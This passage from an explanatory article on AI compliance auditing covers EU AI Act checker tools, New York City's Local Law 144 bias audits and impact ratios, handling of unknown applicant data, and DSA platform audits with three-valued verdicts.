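Most of the benefit of strictness comes from what happens after a verdict, whatever the verdict is called. A company could refuse to release any system whose verdict isn't "supported". A provider would then gain nothing by hiding a bad result. The report could still distinguish a failed requirement from missing evidence, so an engineer could learn from it whether to encrypt a database or find a document.

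### What the public compliance checkers cover

The many smaller companies that will use neither Isabelle nor a pipeline of 43 tests can turn to free online tools that ask about an AI system and report which parts of the Act apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of these tools and studied 12. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as benchmark results or documentation. The researchers ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

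They also recorded which articles each tool dealt with:

| Article | Subject | Tools out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Banned practices | 10 |
| 6 | Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| 50 | Telling people about AI and marking its output | 9 |
| 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | Risk management, data, documentation, instructions, human oversight | 5 each |
| 12 | Logs | 4 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 4 |
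| 27 | Assessing effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

Coverage can overstate how much a tool checks, because a chatbot can mention an article without checking anything about it. Six of the eight questionnaires choose each question based on earlier answers, and none of those six covers any of Articles 9 to 15. They typically stop after classifying the system, which a user can do by answering questions. Checking data governance or robustness requires datasets, logs and test results.

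Tao and colleagues give no accuracy score. They did not set a definitive legal answer for each output, because the right answer can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. They do describe individual errors. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classified a system as banned, but when running on GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and changed it after the user objected. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

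The reports also hedge heavily, with a word such as "may" or "likely" in 65% of sentences on average. Some caution is right, since a tool often lacks facts that determine how the law applies. Tao and colleagues recommend that a report give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change. For a credit scorer, that might be: "High-risk. You have not said when this model first went on sale. If that was before 2 December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly, Articles 9 to 15 do not apply." Unlike "obligations may apply", this tells the user what to find out.

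Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identify the user's role. The Act gives different duties to the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it, so a company can get the right risk label and still prepare for the duties of the wrong role.

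## Audit laws in force: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in Europe

Two laws already require regular audits, while the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers very large online platforms and search engines.

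New York passed its law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. For the audit, the city defined the vague term "bias" with a formula.

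### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) compares these rates using an impact ratio:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group*

Auditors calculate it separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from DCWP's own example of a tool that screens CVs:

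| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| Race | White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Race | Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Both | White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Both | Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. As a formula, the rule reads:

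*For every group g: selection rate of g ≥ 0.8 × the highest selection rate of any group*

The last row breaks the rule, and for the tool in DCWP's other worked example, which scores applicants for "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with either set of results could still comply with Local Law 144. The law sets no pass mark and, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires no specific action whatever the audit results. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, which other agencies enforce.

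An employer can therefore truthfully say that its tool "has had an independent bias audit" even when the audit found large disparities. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 bias audits, all they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor marked a tool as failing.

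The formula can also miss disparities. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

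A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool measures what the employer thinks it does. Even a tool that picked applicants at random, and so measured nothing about them, would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer who treats a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence is making a claim that the data don't support, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers.

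### When 250 applicants have no recorded group

DCWP's CV-screening example has a note under its tables: the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the calculations leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues show how much such a gap could matter. If x applicants are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

*selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)*

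At the lower extreme, everyone missing belongs to this group and the tool rejected them all. At the upper extreme, it selected them all. Dividing both by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. Applied to DCWP's example, the method gives these results:

| Group | Reported ratio | Lowest | Highest | Is the ratio at least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 | supported |
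| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 | undetermined |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 | undetermined |

The method keeps every other group's rate fixed, so its ranges can be slightly too narrow. If some of the 250 were rejected women and others were selected men, both rates would change, and the lowest possible ratio for women would be 0.807 instead of 0.808, which is still high enough. The claim about women therefore holds for every way of filling in the missing data, as supervaluation requires.

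A much less extreme assumption would bring the ratio for Black applicants below 0.8. It would be enough if 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected and the rate for White applicants stayed the same.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 125 of the 250, at most 125 rejected Black applicants are missing from the figures, and the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.64, which still doesn't settle the question. DCWP forbids auditors to use software to infer an applicant's race or sex. This keeps guesses out of the data but leaves these applicants' race or sex unknown.

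In 83% of the real audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where auditors disclosed the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption about them. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure was 28%.

A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79. DCWP sets no standard for statistical significance, but an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio, which is the only one below 0.8 in the example. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate,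 so a reader could calculate the ratio.

### Errors that a program could have caught

DCWP's example also contains a contradiction. In the table for race, the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table that combines race and sex, it selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections. With the second set of figures, the ratio would be 0.84. A program that compared the totals would have found the contradiction.

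Real audits contain similar errors. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Most of these came from differing views on which groups to count when identifying the most selected group. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

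Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard, machine-readable format, which would make these checks easy. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their company built to automate the law's tests, but they still list data reliability among the problems that need attention.

Checking the arithmetic can't show where the numbers came from. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit, so even a correct ratio might be weak evidence of how that employer treats its own applicants.

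Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A more exact formula wouldn't help an auditor who couldn't get the data needed to calculate it.

### Why a missing notice did not prove a violation

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found:

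| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. But an employer breaks the notice rule only if two things are true:

*violation = (the tool is covered by the law) ∧ (the employer gave candidates no notice)*

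The students couldn't establish either. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and under DCWP's rules they would have different consequences:

| Possible reason | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No |
| The employer has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if the employer is wrong |
| The employer sent the notice by email or post | No, for the notice |
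| The document is online but hard to find | Possibly, because it must be "clear and conspicuous" |
| The employer has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| The employer had an audit and chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |

The second reason is particularly hard to check. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30% and an interview 70%, so the law doesn't apply unless that employer also uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

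This definition is precise enough to write in logic, and a program could have corrected some employers' mistakes. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that doesn't exempt them, because the law can also cover a tool based on how much weight its output gets or whether it can overrule other conclusions. However, applying the definition requires knowing how each employer uses its tool, and only the employer has that information. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

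Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They stress that the term describes what the public knows, not a third state between obeying the law and breaking it. Dubois made the same distinction when he objected to Belnap's logic.

In Zhao's terms, a missing entry proves a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete. New York has no central record. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public repository and would require employers to register an audit there before using a covered tool. This would make published audits much easier to find, but it wouldn't show which employers should have registered one. To show that, employers would also have to declare which hiring tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt.

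### Which results get published

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students studied were below 0.8, but employers had good reasons to publish only favourable results. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate comes to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the person suing.

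In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Some also said many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

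The results looked less favourable in Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is based on ratios and the other on audits. An audit with 20 ratios has 20 chances to include a low one. Both collections contain only what employers, vendors and auditors chose to publish, so neither can show how common biased tools are.

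### The Comptroller checks the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

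Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits. The violations are only potential, but since both teams had the same documents, missing evidence can't explain most of the difference. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A program could have checked the simpler requirements, such as whether an audit was less than a year old and included every required figure. Someone would have to investigate whether an auditor was independent.

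DCWP took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so the counts of 1 and 17 don't cover employers that published nothing. Those employers were the vast majority in the students' study.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Applicants also often cannot tell that an employer used such a tool. DCWP would probably have received few complaints whether or not employers were obeying the law, so the low number is weak evidence of compliance.

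DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Its approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive DCWP enforcement in general, citing a new commissioner and more money and staff.

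Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Connecticut's law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Courts may still consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues for discrimination.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Companies have much less freedom to decide whether the DSA applies to them. The European Commission designates very large platforms by name once they reach an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so anyone can see which companies must be audited. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. They must publish the audit reports but may remove confidential information.

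The auditor gives one of three opinions on whether the platform met its obligations:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it won't.

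None of the three opinions means "undetermined". An auditor who can't examine some element, or can't reach an opinion, must explain the circumstances and reasons in the report. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess, but anyone who only counts the opinions will miss these explanations.

The rules on recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that a user sees, show how this might work. Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer at least one option for each of its recommender systems that isn't based on profiling the user. As a formula, this is:

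*For every recommender system r, there is an option o such that r offers o and o does not use profiling.*

Suppose a platform has three recommender systems, for its home feed, its videos and its suggested accounts. The auditor confirms that the first two have such an option but can't get the records needed to check the third. The claim about the whole platform is then undetermined, as the claim about the bank's chatbot was when one test result was missing.

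This duty is fairly easy to formalise, although someone has to decide what counts as profiling. A program could list every recommender system and test whether choosing the alternative removes personal data from the ranking. Other duties in the DSA are much vaguer. For example, a platform's measures against serious risks to society must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which raises the same difficulty as "appropriate" in the AI Act.

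Kekatos and colleagues argue that the DSA's yearly audits and the AI Act's assessments create demand for evidence that others can check, and that formal methods could supply it. But most of the works they found on formalising such obligations were regulations and background material, not usable methods.

### Older ways to report that an auditor doesn't know

Other kinds of audit have dealt with missing evidence for much longer. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators give each requirement one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has done the work needed to change it. A product passes overall only if it passes every part, and it fails if it fails any part. These are the rules for "and" in Kleene's logic, with inconclusive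 as U.

With this order of work, if an evaluator forgets a test, the verdict stays inconclusive and the product can't pass. A system that started from "pass" and looked for problems would count the forgotten test in the product's favour. This mistake is common, and the clinical researchers' program made a similar one when it reported some timeouts as "holds".

Financial auditors separate two questions: what the problem is, and how much of the accounts it could affect. If they find no significant problem, they give a clean opinion. Otherwise, international auditing standards provide three others:

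| Problem | Significant but limited | Significant and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A disclaimer means that the auditor expresses no opinion on the accounts. It is a final result that the company's investors and lenders can read, whereas the Common Criteria's "inconclusive" is where an evaluation starts. A qualified opinion is less clear because it can mean either that the auditor found an error or that the auditor lacked evidence. The auditor has to explain which it was.

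An auditor of New York's example CV-screening tool could use the same approach. On the four-fifths rule, the auditor could give a clean opinion for sex, because the 250 unknown applicants can't bring the ratio for women or men below 0.8. For race, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion and explain why. If three of the 250 were Native American applicants whom the tool rejected, that group's ratio could fall from 0.85 to 0.79. The employer would then know it needed to find out the race of more applicants before anyone could settle the question.
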